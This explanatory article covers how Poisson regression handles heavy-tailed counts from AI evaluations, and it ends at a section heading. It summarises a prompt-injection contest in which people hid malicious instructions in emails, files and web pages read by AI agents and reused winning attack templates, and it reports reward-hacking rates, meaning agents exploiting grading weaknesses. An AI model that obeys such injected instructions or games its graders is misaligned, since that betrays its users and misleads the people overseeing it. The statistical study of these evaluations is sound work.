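# Heavy-tailed counts in AI evaluations: when a few extreme cases decide a Poisson regression, and what safety reports should check

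## What does Poisson regression assume about a count?

Poisson regression relates the expected number of events to one or more predictors, and it is the usual first model for counts in medicine, ecology and criminology. AI safety research produces counts too, such as the attacks that get past a model's safeguards or the incidents a company logs in a month. Poisson regression assumes that counts scatter around their expected value by a modest, known amount, but counts from AI evaluations often scatter far more. Some are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. One or two extreme cases can then determine how large a trend looks, its apparent direction and how certain it seems.

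### Where AI evaluations produce counts

A count outcome is a whole number of events recorded for one unit, such as a person, a model, a deployment or a month. In red teaming, a person or program tries to make a model misbehave in order to test it, and the successful attempts can be counted. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people made 82 attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of language models, and 52 succeeded, an average of 2.6 per person. Each session lasted 45 minutes, except one that ended ten minutes early at the participant's request. That participant had less exposure, the statistical term for the opportunity for events to occur.

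Public competitions produce much larger counts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a contest in which people hid malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An analyst could count successes per model, which average about 665, or per participant, which average about 19. The average of 19 describes few participants well, because a small number of skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the results.

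A study can also count jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards, with the model as the unit. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that for some models an expert attacker's skill multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by an order of magnitude. The count therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. For incidents, the natural unit is often a month. The series in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has a mean of 0.62 incidents per month, with none in 57% of months and no more than four in any month.

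### Counts and proportions

None of this applies directly to a benchmark score. A model that answers 200 questions can get at most 200 right, so the natural description is a binomial distribution with *n* trials, a probability *p* of success on each, a mean of *np* and a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards agency, treats benchmark accuracy this way, as a proportion of correct outputs. Red-teaming data can take the same form. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) labelled each of 20,812 attack-response pairs a success or a failure and fitted a binomial model to the labels. A Poisson count, such as the number of incidents in a month, has no fixed upper limit.

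The same data can often be treated as either a binomial outcome or a count, depending on what the analyst holds fixed. The twenty red teamers succeeded in 63% of their attempts. For a fixed number of attempts, their successes are binomial, with a variance only 37% of the mean, so a Poisson model would overstate the scatter. Successes per 45-minute session are a count, since a faster red teamer can fit in more attempts. The distinction hardly matters in the prompt-injection contest, where success rates ran from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts and the binomial variance was therefore between 99.5% and 91.5% of the mean. The binomial distribution approaches the Poisson as trials become many and success on each becomes rare.

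A researcher can also turn a count into a yes-or-no outcome. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through simulated workplace tasks and had AI judges label each test episode safe or unsafe and count the actions that triggered the label. Their headline rates use the label, so an episode with one unauthorised disclosure weighs as much as an episode with ten. This keeps a single bad episode from dominating the average but discards how bad it was. Medical reviewers face the same choice with heart attacks or hospital stays, which a patient can have more than once.

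### The Poisson distribution

A Poisson distribution has one parameter, λ, the expected count. The probability of seeing exactly *k* events is

P(*Y* = *k*) = λ^*k* · e^(−λ) / *k*!

and both the mean and the variance equal λ. Once an analyst has estimated the average, the model leaves no freedom about the spread.

The monthly incident series roughly follows this pattern. With λ = 0.62, the formula gives e^(−0.62), or 54% of months without an incident, compared with 57% in the data. The variance is 0.75 rather than the 0.62 expected under Poisson, and adding a parameter for the spread barely improved the fit.

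A Poisson distribution makes counts far above its mean very unlikely. If successes per red teamer followed a Poisson distribution with the mean of 2.6 found above, the standard deviation would be 1.6, and only about one red teamer in 2,700 would have ten or more successes. An analyst who finds such a person in a group of twenty has reason to doubt that the counts follow this distribution, or at least that everyone in the group shares the same λ.

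### From distribution to regression

Regression lets λ differ between units according to a predictor *x*. A straight line for λ itself would not do, because a sloping line eventually predicts negative counts. The usual solution, as the textbook chapter *Poisson Regression* explains, is to make the logarithm of the expected count linear:

log(λ) = β₀ + β₁*x*

Statisticians call the logarithm here the log link. Raising *x* by one step adds β₁ to log(λ), which multiplies λ by e^β₁, the rate ratio. A rate ratio of 0.5 means each step halves the expected count, so two steps leave a quarter of it. Unlike the equation for ordinary linear regression, this one has no separate error term, because λ determines both the average and the scatter.

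Units with unequal exposure need one more term. If *T* is the exposure, in hours or attempts or miles driven, then the rate is λ/*T*, and a model for the log of the rate rearranges into

log(λ) = β₀ + β₁*x* + log(*T*)

The last term, the offset, is a predictor whose coefficient is fixed at 1 instead of being estimated. For the red teamer who stopped after 35 minutes, it lowers the expected number of successes to 35/45, or 78%, of the number for a full 45-minute session.

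Setting the coefficient to exactly 1 assumes that twice the exposure brings twice the events. This assumption can fail because red teamers may tire, learn, or run out of ideas. It held up fairly well in the prompt-injection contest, at least in aggregate. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against every model grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts.

### An example by hand

The following numbers are invented. A company runs an AI agent for 3,000 hours under an old safeguard and logs 12 incidents. It then runs the agent for 9,000 hours under a new safeguard and logs 18. On the raw counts the new safeguard looks worse by half. Exposure reverses that:

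| Invented data | Incidents | Hours | Incidents per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard | 12 | 3,000 | 4 |
| New safeguard | 18 | 9,000 | 2 |

The rate ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. A Poisson regression with an offset for hours, and with *x* set to 0 for the old safeguard and 1 for the new, gives the same ratio on the log scale, β₁ = log(0.5) = −0.693.

For the uncertainty, Cochrane, the organisation behind a standard handbook on reviewing medical trials, works on the log scale too. The standard error of the log rate ratio is approximately the square root of the sum of one over each count:

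√(1/12 + 1/18) = √0.1389 = 0.373

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.693, from −1.424 to 0.037. Exponentiating these endpoints gives a rate ratio between 0.24 and 1.04. The best estimate is that the new safeguard halved the incident rate, but the data are also compatible with a cut of three quarters or with no change.

The standard error depends only on the numbers of events, so 18 incidents contribute the same amount to it whether they occurred in 900 hours or 9,000. The formula also assumes that each count's variance equals its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The variance of the log of a count is roughly the count's variance divided by the square of its mean, which simplifies to one over the mean only under that assumption. If the true variance were four times the mean, the standard error would double and the interval would run from about 0.12 to 2.2. An analyst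 cannot detect this from the two totals, 12 and 18, and would need the counts behind them, by week or by deployment.

### Three separate assumptions

NIST advises evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. It helps to consider the assumptions of Poisson regression separately, because each can fail while the others hold.

**The mean has the right form.** The log of the expected count must be a linear function of the predictors, after accounting for the offset. In the textbook chapter's data on 1,500 Philippine households, a straight-line model estimates that the number of people living with the head of the household falls by 0.5% for each year of the head's age, with a p-value below one in a million. But the group averages rise from 1.7 people, for heads aged 16 to 20, to 4.5 in the late forties, then decline. The slope is therefore wrong for half the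 data, despite the tiny p-value. A straight-line model of jailbreaks across model generations could mislead in the same way if the counts rose and then fell.

**The variance equals the mean.** This must hold at each value of the predictors, not just across the whole data set. In the same households, the variance is below the mean for heads in their early twenties (1.6 against 2.2) and more than double the mean for heads in their late sixties (8.0 against 3.3). The counts for the older group are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than the fitted model allows. Overdispersion makes the ordinary standard errors too small.

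**The units are independent.** After accounting for the predictors, one unit's count should not help predict another's. An analyst can judge this better from a study's design than from its data. In the prompt-injection contest, participants could adapt a strategy that worked against one model to attack the next, so the success counts for the 13 models are not independent.

### Count regressions on language models

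Researchers already apply count regression to text written by language models, though several have avoided the plain Poisson form. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested whether a model hedges more when its internal state registers the user as less competent. They had three small open models reply to the opening prompts of 2,000 real conversations, then counted the terms in each reply that appeared on short lists of hedges and related vague or puffed-up wording. Their main predictors were the outputs of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate how warm and how competent the prompt's author seems. Exponentiating the coefficients shows that an increase from 0 to 1 in the competence probe's output went with about a third as many such terms in the two Llama models, and half as many in OLMo-2.

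For this they used a negative binomial model, which extends Poisson regression with a parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. They write that a Poisson model "would also be applicable" but that they preferred not to assume the mean and variance were equal. That is a sensible precaution, but the appendix they cite for the choice lists only average counts, roughly 0.6 to 1.2 terms per reply, and no variances, so a reader cannot tell whether it was necessary. They also entered the length of the reply as an ordinary predictor with a free coefficient. The model would have described hedges per word if they had used the log of length as an offset instead.

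*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), a study of AI search tools, took a different approach because its data had an excess of zeros. It counted the relevant websites that a model visited but did not cite, across 13,929 queries. Most answers had no such omissions, so the analysis first modelled whether there were any and then used a negative binomial component to model how many.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets out a procedure for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend. An auditor asks a model the same question many times and counts the brands in each answer. The procedure calls for a negative binomial model because brand counts supposedly vary more than a Poisson model allows. Each prompt, each model and each pairing of the two gets its own baseline, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. In one comparison, Google's Gemini named 11.3 brands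 per answer when asked for gift ideas for male recipients and 12.9 for female recipients, a rate ratio of 0.88 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.02.

A corrected version of the paper then removed much of the evidence for the extra variance. The Gemini counts have a mean of 11.76 and a variance of 11.94, which are almost equal, as a Poisson distribution requires. In a second data set, the variance across repeated answers to one question was only 0.17 to 0.31 times the mean. A likely reason is that a model names much the same few brands every time. The counts could not exceed 50, the number of brands on the tracking list, but their averages of about three are too far below that limit for it to explain so low a ratio. When Żatuchin pooled the answers across all 250 questions, the variance rose to between 1.40 and 1.54 times the mean, because some questions draw many brand names and others draw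 few.

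## Why do counts from AI evaluations vary more than a Poisson model allows?

Red-teaming and incident counts combine results from novices and experts, and from easy and hard scenarios, much as Żatuchin's audit pooled its 250 questions. One event can also lead to others, since a red teamer who finds a working attack will probably use it again. Either mechanism can push the variance above the mean, which is more than a Poisson model allows. Whether it also makes a huge count plausible depends on the tail of the distribution.

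### Units with different rates

In an invented group of red teamers, half have an expected count of 1 and half have an expected count of 7, and each person's actual count follows a Poisson distribution. The group average is 4, so an analyst who assumes that everyone has the same expected count will expect a variance of 4. The true variance is 13. Poisson scatter around each person's expected count contributes 4, and the difference between the two expected counts contributes 9, because each is 3 away from the average and the variance uses the square of that distance.

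The same sum works for any spread of rates. If a unit's rate λ is itself random, with mean μ, then the variance of the count *Y* splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | λ)] + Var(E[*Y* | λ]) = E[λ] + Var(λ) = μ + Var(λ)

The second step uses the fact that a Poisson count's mean and variance both equal λ. Since Var(λ) cannot be negative, unequal rates can only add variance.

A full model needs a distribution for the rates, usually the gamma distribution, which is positive and skewed to the right. Valiquette, Toulemonde and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions*, credit this choice to a 1920 paper by Greenwood and Yule on repeated accidents and attacks of disease. Gamma rates with mean μ and variance αμ² give negative binomial counts with variance μ + αμ². To get α, divide the rates' standard deviation by their mean and square the result.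 When α = 0, every unit has the same rate and the model is Poisson.

The squared term suits a regression with a log link, because a predictor that doubles every rate also doubles the differences between them, which quadruples the variance of the rates.

Setting α = 1 keeps the algebra short, because the gamma distribution then reduces to an exponential one. Averaging the Poisson probability over exponential rates gives

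P(*Y* = *k*) = ∫ (λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!) · (1/μ) e^(−λ/μ) dλ = (1/(1 + μ)) · (μ/(1 + μ))^*k*

For a mean of 4, the probability of *k* events is 0.2 × 0.8^*k*. The variance is 4 + 16 = 20, five times the Poisson value. A fifth of the units have no events, compared with fewer than 2% under a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

When the mean is small, the squared term adds little to the variance, so a series with few events can look Poisson even if its underlying rates differ widely. The monthly incident series, with a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, has an α of about 0.34. Taken at face value, this means the monthly rates have a standard deviation equal to 58% of their mean, but that variation raises the variance of the counts only about a fifth above the Poisson value.

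### Reuse of a working attack

Red teamers with identical abilities can produce the same scatter if each success makes the next one easier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone starts at one success per hour and that each success raises that person's rate by one per hour, because they now have a working attack to adapt. After 97 minutes the expected count is 4 and the variance is 20. The counts follow the same negative binomial distribution just derived. In general, if the rate starts at *a* and rises by *b* with each success, then α = *b*/*a*.

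Final totals therefore cannot show whether some people were better from the start or had early luck and reused what worked. Timestamps can help, because a person's successes speed up under reuse but come at a steady rate if people simply have different fixed rates. If most successes come from reuse, developers may be able to prevent many of them by blocking a single attack.

### Events that share a cause

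Some events occur in groups, which statisticians call clusters. One attack template may work in several scenarios, or one software bug may cause several incidents in the same month. If the number of flaws follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, and each flaw causes five events, the mean count of events is 4. The variance is 0.8 × 25 = 20, because multiplying a count by five multiplies its variance by 25.

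When clusters of successes differ in size, the ratio of variance to mean equals the average squared cluster size divided by the average cluster size. Because the sizes are squared, the largest clusters contribute most to this ratio. A hundred successes from a hundred separate discoveries therefore give a much more precise estimate than a hundred successes from six discoveries.

### Units that cannot have an event

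Some units have a rate of zero. A person may sign up for a contest and never take part, or a deployment may lack the tool that an attack needs. If half the units have a rate of zero and the other half have a rate of 8, the mean is 4 and the variance is again 20. In general, if a fraction π of units have a rate of zero and the rest all have the same rate, the variance is μ + μ²π/(1 − π), where μ is the mean.

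*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day red-teaming contest with 11 challenges and 504 registrants. Participants recorded 1,772 solves, or 3.5 per registrant. A Poisson distribution with that mean would leave about 15 registrants with no solves, but 287 solved nothing and 72 solved all 11. The counts cannot be exactly Poisson because nobody could solve more than 11 challenges, but that cap does not explain the excess zeros.

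The 287 may include both people who never started and people who tried and failed. The contest logs distinguish these groups for the final challenge. Of the 217 teams that had solved at least one challenge, 143 did not solve the last one, including 47 that never launched it and 96 that launched it without success. The 47 had no exposure, so a Poisson regression with an offset must exclude them because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

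The other 96 zeros also come from teams of differing strength. Of the 124 teams with ten or more solves, 73 solved the final challenge, compared with one of the 46 weaker teams that tried it. This comparison slightly favours the stronger group, because that challenge counts towards the ten solves. Even so, most of the weaker teams probably had almost no chance of solving the final challenge.

### Overdispersion is not the same as a heavy tail

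Every row of the following table has a mean of 4 and a variance of 20. The rows differ in how many units have zero events and in the chance that a unit reaches 64 events, sixteen times the mean.

| Invented source of the variation | Units with no events | Chance of 64 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Half the units have rate 0, half have rate 8 | 50% | below 1 in 10^30 |
| Flaws that bring five events each | 45% | 1 in 240 billion |
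| Gamma rates, or reuse of successes | 20% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Lognormal rates | 13% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Power-law rates | 4% | about 1 in 2,800 |

For the negative binomial in the third row, the probability of a count of at least *k* is 0.8^*k*, which is about 6 in 10 million when *k* is 64. Each further event multiplies the probability by 0.8, so the tail falls geometrically, the whole-number equivalent of exponentially. A heavy tail falls more slowly. The negative binomial is therefore overdispersed but not heavy-tailed, and an analyst who switches to it from a Poisson model still assumes that extreme counts are very rare.

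Lognormal rates, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, arise when a rate is the product of many factors, such as skill, speed and persistence. Under a power law, doubling a threshold always divides the chance that the rate exceeds it by the same number. Valiquette and colleagues prove how each choice of rate distribution affects the counts. They divide the probability of exceeding *n* + 1 events by the probability of exceeding *n*, and let *n* grow. With gamma rates, the ratio approaches a value between 0 and 1, which is 0.8 in the example. With lognormal or power-law rates, it approaches 1, so a unit that has already reached a very high count is likely to go well beyond it. If the rates have an upper limit, the ratio approaches 0, as in an ordinary Poisson distribution.

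Counts from real red teaming have a limit, since nobody can make unlimited attempts in a 45-minute session. A heavy-tailed model can at best describe the counts below that limit. The limit may still be far above any count that a Poisson or negative binomial model would predict.

Analysts can rarely tell from a small sample which tail is present, because the distributions differ most where data are scarcest. In a group of twenty red teamers, the chance that anyone reaches 64 successes is about 0.2% in the lognormal row and 0.7% in the power-law row. The sample will almost always contain only ordinary counts, which several models fit about equally well. The number of zeros is only a weak clue, because the expected number is four in the gamma row and two or three in the lognormal row.

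Valiquette and colleagues measured the difficulty by simulating samples of 250 counts from known distributions and choosing the best-fitting of four families (the power-law-like Fréchet, the lognormal, the gamma and the uniform). Across eight settings, the procedure picked the wrong family in 11 to 46 of 100 samples. It mistook gamma rates for lognormal ones in 22 or 23 of 100. The conditions were favourable because there were no predictors to estimate and the correct family was always among the candidates. Most red-teaming studies have far fewer than 250 units.

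Looking only at the extremes does not solve the problem. A second simulation drew samples of 1,000 counts and examined only those above the 97.5th percentile. In one of the power-law settings, this left about 22 counts per sample, and in 61.5% of the samples the test could not distinguish the tail from one that falls exponentially.

### The prompt-injection competition

The contest on hidden instructions for AI agents shows several of these mechanisms. Gray Swan AI, which hosted it, offered $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, used four in a pilot round and left that round out of their final results. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when it looked promising. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them. Of those submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8%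 of submissions.

The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for about 88% of the activity. That works out to an average of 152 successes each, compared with 2.5 for the other 414. Even if everyone within each group had scored the same, the variance across participants would be about 2,150, with a mean of 18.6. A Poisson model with one shared rate sets the variance equal to the mean, so the actual variance is at least 115 times what the model allows. To match it, a negative binomial model would need a dispersion parameter α of at least 6, and its tail would then fall by less than 1% with each extra success. Over the range of counts in a contest, that is hard to tell from a truly heavy-tailed distribution.

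The concentration of successes among a few participants seems to reflect the number of attempts at least as much as the skill Dziemian and colleagues credit for it, because the share of about 88% applies to attempts and submissions as well as to successes. If the same people led on all three measures, their success rate per attempt was close to everyone else's, and they scored more mainly because they tried about sixty times as often. An offset for attempts would then absorb much of the variance. It would not fully solve the problem, because the number of attempts is partly a result of earlier success. People who are succeeding have a reason to keep going, particularly when there is prize money.

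The texts of the attacks show reuse. The organisers built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks and searched it for near-identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios. They found five clusters containing 117 attacks in total. The largest had 63 attacks, all from one person, which worked against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Three other people each supplied all the attacks in one cluster, and these clusters had 18, 11 and 6 attacks. Nine people contributed to the fifth cluster.

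The clusters make up only 4% of the benchmark, but the benchmark was not designed to measure repetition. It holds at most nine attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, so a heavily reused template appears in it less often than in the contest. The full count removed only exact duplicates against the same model in the same scenario, so a participant who changed one word could score again.

If the Poisson rate were constant, the slope of successes against attempts would change only by chance. The curves are roughly linear overall but contain jumps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and Qwen3 VL 235B, they steepen somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants found effective strategies and reused them. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 have sharper jumps, which coincide with the discovery of templates that worked widely. SecAlign's curve also flattens for a while because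 of a technical fault.

Despite this, Dziemian and colleagues argue that their ranking reflects the models rather than the attackers. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and models with more attackers did not show clearly higher attack success rates. Participants saw randomly assigned code names instead of model names, so they could not seek out a model with a reputation for being weak. The ranking also stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and every model except GPT-5.1, which joined late, received at least about 9,000 attempts.

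Similar numbers of attackers are weak evidence when 50 people do most of the attacking, because the results depend on how those 50 divided their time. A rerun of the benchmark attacks is more persuasive because the organisers used the same attacks against every model, leaving out the image-based ones for models that cannot read images. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the most vulnerable model in the contest, had a success rate of 45% in the rerun, below Qwen3 VL 235B at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%.

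It would take much more overdispersion to explain the large gaps in the ranking than the small ones. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) as against Opus 4.5 (0.5%). On the log scale used in the earlier safeguard example, the Poisson standard errors would have to be about eleven times too small for chance to explain that difference. For the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), they would have to be only about one and a half times too small, assuming that each model received the contest's average of 20,900 attempts.

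The published confidence intervals do not allow for any of this. For the tool-use scenarios, in which agents operate things like shopping or home-automation tools, the success rate is 4.82% with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. If attempts are independent, the half-width of such an interval is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a half-width of 0.14 percentage points implies an *n* of about 90,000. The intervals for coding and computer use imply roughly 85,000 and 38,000. The total of 213,000 is somewhat short of the 271,588 attempts but far more than the 464 participants or 41 scenarios. Intervals this narrow come from treating nearly every attempt as independent.

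A rough correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person and *m* is the number of attempts per person, an average that gives more weight to people who made more attempts. If 50 people made 88% of the tool-use attempts, *m* is about 1,400. Even a correlation of 0.01 would multiply the variance by 15 and widen the interval to about 4.3% to 5.4%. This interval covers only the 18 tool-use scenarios tested. Generalising to other tool use adds uncertainty that more attempts on the same scenarios cannot reduce.

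### Concentration by task

Scenarios can differ as much as people do. Of about 12,000 attack attempts against Opus 4.5, roughly 60 succeeded, in 13 of 37 scenarios. If 60 successes had landed at random across equally difficult scenarios, about seven scenarios would have had none, but 24 had none. Uneven effort may explain some of the gap, because contest participants chose which scenarios to attack, but the total of 60 clearly does not reflect a risk spread evenly over the model's tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios, but its failure rate varied with the type of task. Attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% of the time when it used tools.

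Reward hacking, where an agent scores by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task, also varies by task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on four families of multi-step tasks. The reported rate for OpenAI's o3 ranged from 7.5% on data pipelines to 14.5% on performance optimisation, so the choice of task family alone could nearly double the model's count. The rate can also rise with difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no reward hacking on the standard tasks but a rate of 1.2% on harder versions of them.

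Thaman also joined steps into chains of up to seven and found that the rate of reward hacking rises sharply at a length of five. The proposed reason is that agents can check their own work in the first four steps, while the fifth is the first that the grader scores against hidden criteria. If that is right, the events share a cause in the design of the tasks, and the same models would show more reward hacking on a benchmark with more long chains.

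The counts behind these percentages are small, and some of the percentages do not match them. Each model attempted ten instances of each task family, with six steps per instance, or 60 steps per family. One event in 60 is 1.7%, so reported family rates as low as 0.3% cannot be simple shares of the runs described. The confidence intervals are also calculated as if each step were independent, although six steps belong to the same task. For the chains, each model attempted five of each length, or 65 across all 13 models, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five chains.

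## How can a few high counts reverse a fitted trend?

Poisson regression estimates averages, and a single very high count can change an average a lot. In the invented data below, ten red teamers attack an old model and ten others attack a new one, all for the same length of time.

| Invented data | Successes per red teamer | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3, 5, 2, 4, 6, 3, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 40 | 4 |
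| New model | 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 2, 3, 1, 2, 64 | 80 | 8 |

One person's 64 successes against the new model reverse the result of the Poisson regression. With everyone included, the rate ratio is 8/4 = 2.0, with a 95% interval from 1.37 to 2.92, so the new model looks twice as easy to attack. Without that person, the new model's mean falls to 16/9, or about 1.8, and the rate ratio becomes 0.44, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.79, so the new model looks less than half as easy to attack. The other nine people who attacked the new model each had three or fewer successes, compared with three of the ten who attacked the old model.

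Both results are statistically significant. The *z* statistic is the log of the rate ratio divided by its standard error, and analysts conventionally call a result significant when *z* is beyond ±1.96. Here *z* is 3.6 with the 64 and −2.7 without it, and the p-values are 0.0003 and 0.006. An analyst who ran only one of these fits would see no sign of a problem in its p-value.

### The equation behind the fit

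A Poisson regression picks the coefficients that make the observed counts as probable as possible. If *y* is a unit's count and μ is the count the model fits to it, the log of the Poisson probability is

*y* log(μ) − μ − log(*y*!)

Since log(μ) = β₀ + β₁*x*, this equals

*y*(β₀ + β₁*x*) − e^(β₀ + β₁*x*) − log(*y*!)

The derivative with respect to β₁ is *xy* − *x*μ, or *x*(*y* − μ). At the best fit, these derivatives add up to zero across all units:

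Σ *x*(*y* − μ) = 0

Lockhart's *Estimating equations* gives the same condition. Differentiating with respect to β₀ gives a second one, Σ(*y* − μ) = 0. An offset changes μ but not the form of either equation.

Rodríguez, in *Estimation and Testing*, explains these conditions in terms of totals. The fitted counts must have the same total as the observed counts, and when the predictor is a set of groups, the totals must match within each group. The ten people who attacked the new model had 80 successes in total, so the fitted count for each is 8. The count of 64 is 56 above its fitted value, and the other nine counts combined are 56 below theirs.

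A fitted value of 8 doesn't describe anyone in the group. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, a person has a 4% chance of three or fewer successes and a chance below 1 in 10^34 of 64 or more. The fitted value still satisfies the equations because they depend only on the differences between counts and fitted values.

In Poisson regression, a count's influence on the estimate grows in proportion to its raw distance from the fitted value, without limit. Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) show this in *Robust Wald-type tests in GLM with random design* using an influence function, which measures how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of the data shifts to a chosen point. For Poisson regression, this function is a constant times *x*(*y* − μ), which is linear in the count *y* and so has no upper limit. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) reaches the same result for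 studies that fix the predictor values in advance.

Ordinary linear regression solves an equation of the same form, so it has the same weakness. The weakness is worse with heavy-tailed counts because some of them lie much farther from the fit.

In the red-teaming example, every extra success by the tenth person adds 1/40, or 0.025, to the rate ratio:

| Tenth person's successes (invented) | Rate ratio | Standard error of its log | 95% interval |
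|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.284 | 0.26 to 0.78 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.224 | 0.65 to 1.55 |
| 64 | 2.00 | 0.194 | 1.37 to 2.92 |
| 200 | 5.40 | 0.172 | 3.85 to 7.57 |

Suppose the other nineteen scores stay the same and only this person's score changes. The new model looks significantly safer than the old one if that score is 8 or less, and significantly less safe if it is 44 or more. Anything in between gives no significant difference.

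### Leverage

The factor *x* in the equation means that a unit's position also matters. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) defines leverage as the sensitivity of fitted values to changes in the outcome. In a Poisson regression with one predictor, a unit's leverage is

*h* = μ · [1/Σμ + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σμ(*x* − *x̄*)²]

where *x̄* is the average of the predictor, weighted by the fitted counts. This is a special case of the general formula in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026), whose weights reduce to μ under a log link. If a unit's count rises by one event, its own fitted value rises by approximately *h*.

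All twenty red teamers have a leverage of 0.1, since one more success raises the mean of a group of ten by 0.1. The effect of the person who scored 64 therefore comes entirely from the size of that count.

The position of a high count matters more in a trend. The next invented data set gives the number of successful attacks on each of five successive releases of a model, all given the same test.

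| Invented data | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Release 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 40 |
| Fitted to all five | 4.6 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 27.9 |
| Fitted to the first four | 10.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.9 (extrapolated) |
| Leverage, all five | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

When the model is fitted to all five releases, the estimated rate grows by a factor of 1.56 per release (interval 1.30 to 1.89, *z* = 4.7). Without the last release, the factor is 0.79 (interval 0.56 to 1.10, *z* = −1.4). Successful attacks declined in three of the four steps between releases, so a report that they rise by 56% with each release would be wrong about those three.

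The two equations show why the end position has this effect. Raising the whole curve would be enough to make the fitted counts add up to 69. But the surplus lies entirely at the last release, so Σ *x*(*y* − μ) would remain well above zero until the curve also tilted upwards. If the surplus lay in the middle, with *x* measured from there, its *x* would be zero and it would add nothing to that sum. Moving the 40 while keeping the other four counts in order gives the following results:

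| Order of the counts (invented) | Factor per release, all five | Factor without the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 5, 40 | 1.56 (*z* = 4.7) | 0.79 (*z* = −1.4) |
| 10, 8, 40, 6, 5 | 0.92 (*z* = −1.0) | 0.84 (*z* = −1.4) |
| 40, 10, 8, 6, 5 | 0.54 (*z* = −5.8) | 0.79 (*z* = −1.4) |

Placing the 40 in the middle mostly raises the overall level. The fitted count for the third release rises from 7.0 to 13.7, but the trend remains slightly downward. The slope flattens a little because the same difference between early and late releases is smaller relative to the larger total. Placing the 40 at the start turns a weak decline into a steep and highly significant one. A company that ran an unusually successful attack campaign against its first release could therefore appear to have made steady progress since.

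In ordinary linear regression, leverage depends only on the predictor values, and the first and last of five evenly spaced points each have a leverage of 0.6. In a Poisson regression, leverage also depends on the fitted counts, so a high count can increase its own leverage. The fifth release would have a leverage of 0.50 on the curve fitted to the first four. Including its count of 40 in the fit raises the curve and increases that leverage to 0.76.

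High leverage also makes an extreme count harder to spot. *Influence Sketching* (2016) explains that in linear regression the fit follows high-leverage points closely, so their residuals vary little. Here the fifth release is 12.1 above its fitted value, while the fourth is 12.8 below. Dividing each residual by the count's standard deviation under the Poisson model, which is the square root of the fitted value, gives 2.3 for the fifth release, −3.0 for the fourth and 2.5 for the first. An analyst looking for the largest residual would therefore suspect the fourth release, even though its count of 5 fits the earlier decline well. Formal influence measures avoid this mistake by taking leverage into account.

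Basu and colleagues give a real-data example in which one count hides a trend instead of creating one. An Italian survey recorded how many people held a travel credit card at each of 31 income levels. Their Poisson model predicted the number of cardholders from income and the log of the number of people surveyed. The expected number of cardholders rose by about 2.1% for each extra million lira of income, with a p-value of 0.00004. When they changed only the count at the lowest income level, from 0 to 10, the estimated rise fell to 0.9% and the p-value rose to 0.11.

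The same change also distorted the coefficient for the number of people surveyed. In the fitted model, doubling that number went with 2.3 times as many cardholders before the change and only 1.4 times as many after it. So one wrong count can distort the adjustment for exposure as well as the trend, at least when the model estimates that adjustment instead of using an offset.

The effect can also be mild. *regMMD* (Alquier and Gerber, 2025) fitted a Poisson regression to 111 daily ozone readings from New York, with and without the one day above 150. The main coefficients for temperature, wind and sunshine changed by 5% to 13%. The curvature terms for wind and sunshine, which depend more on days at the extremes, changed much more, from 0.95 to 0.56 for wind and from −0.32 to almost zero for sunshine.

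### Extreme values of the predictor

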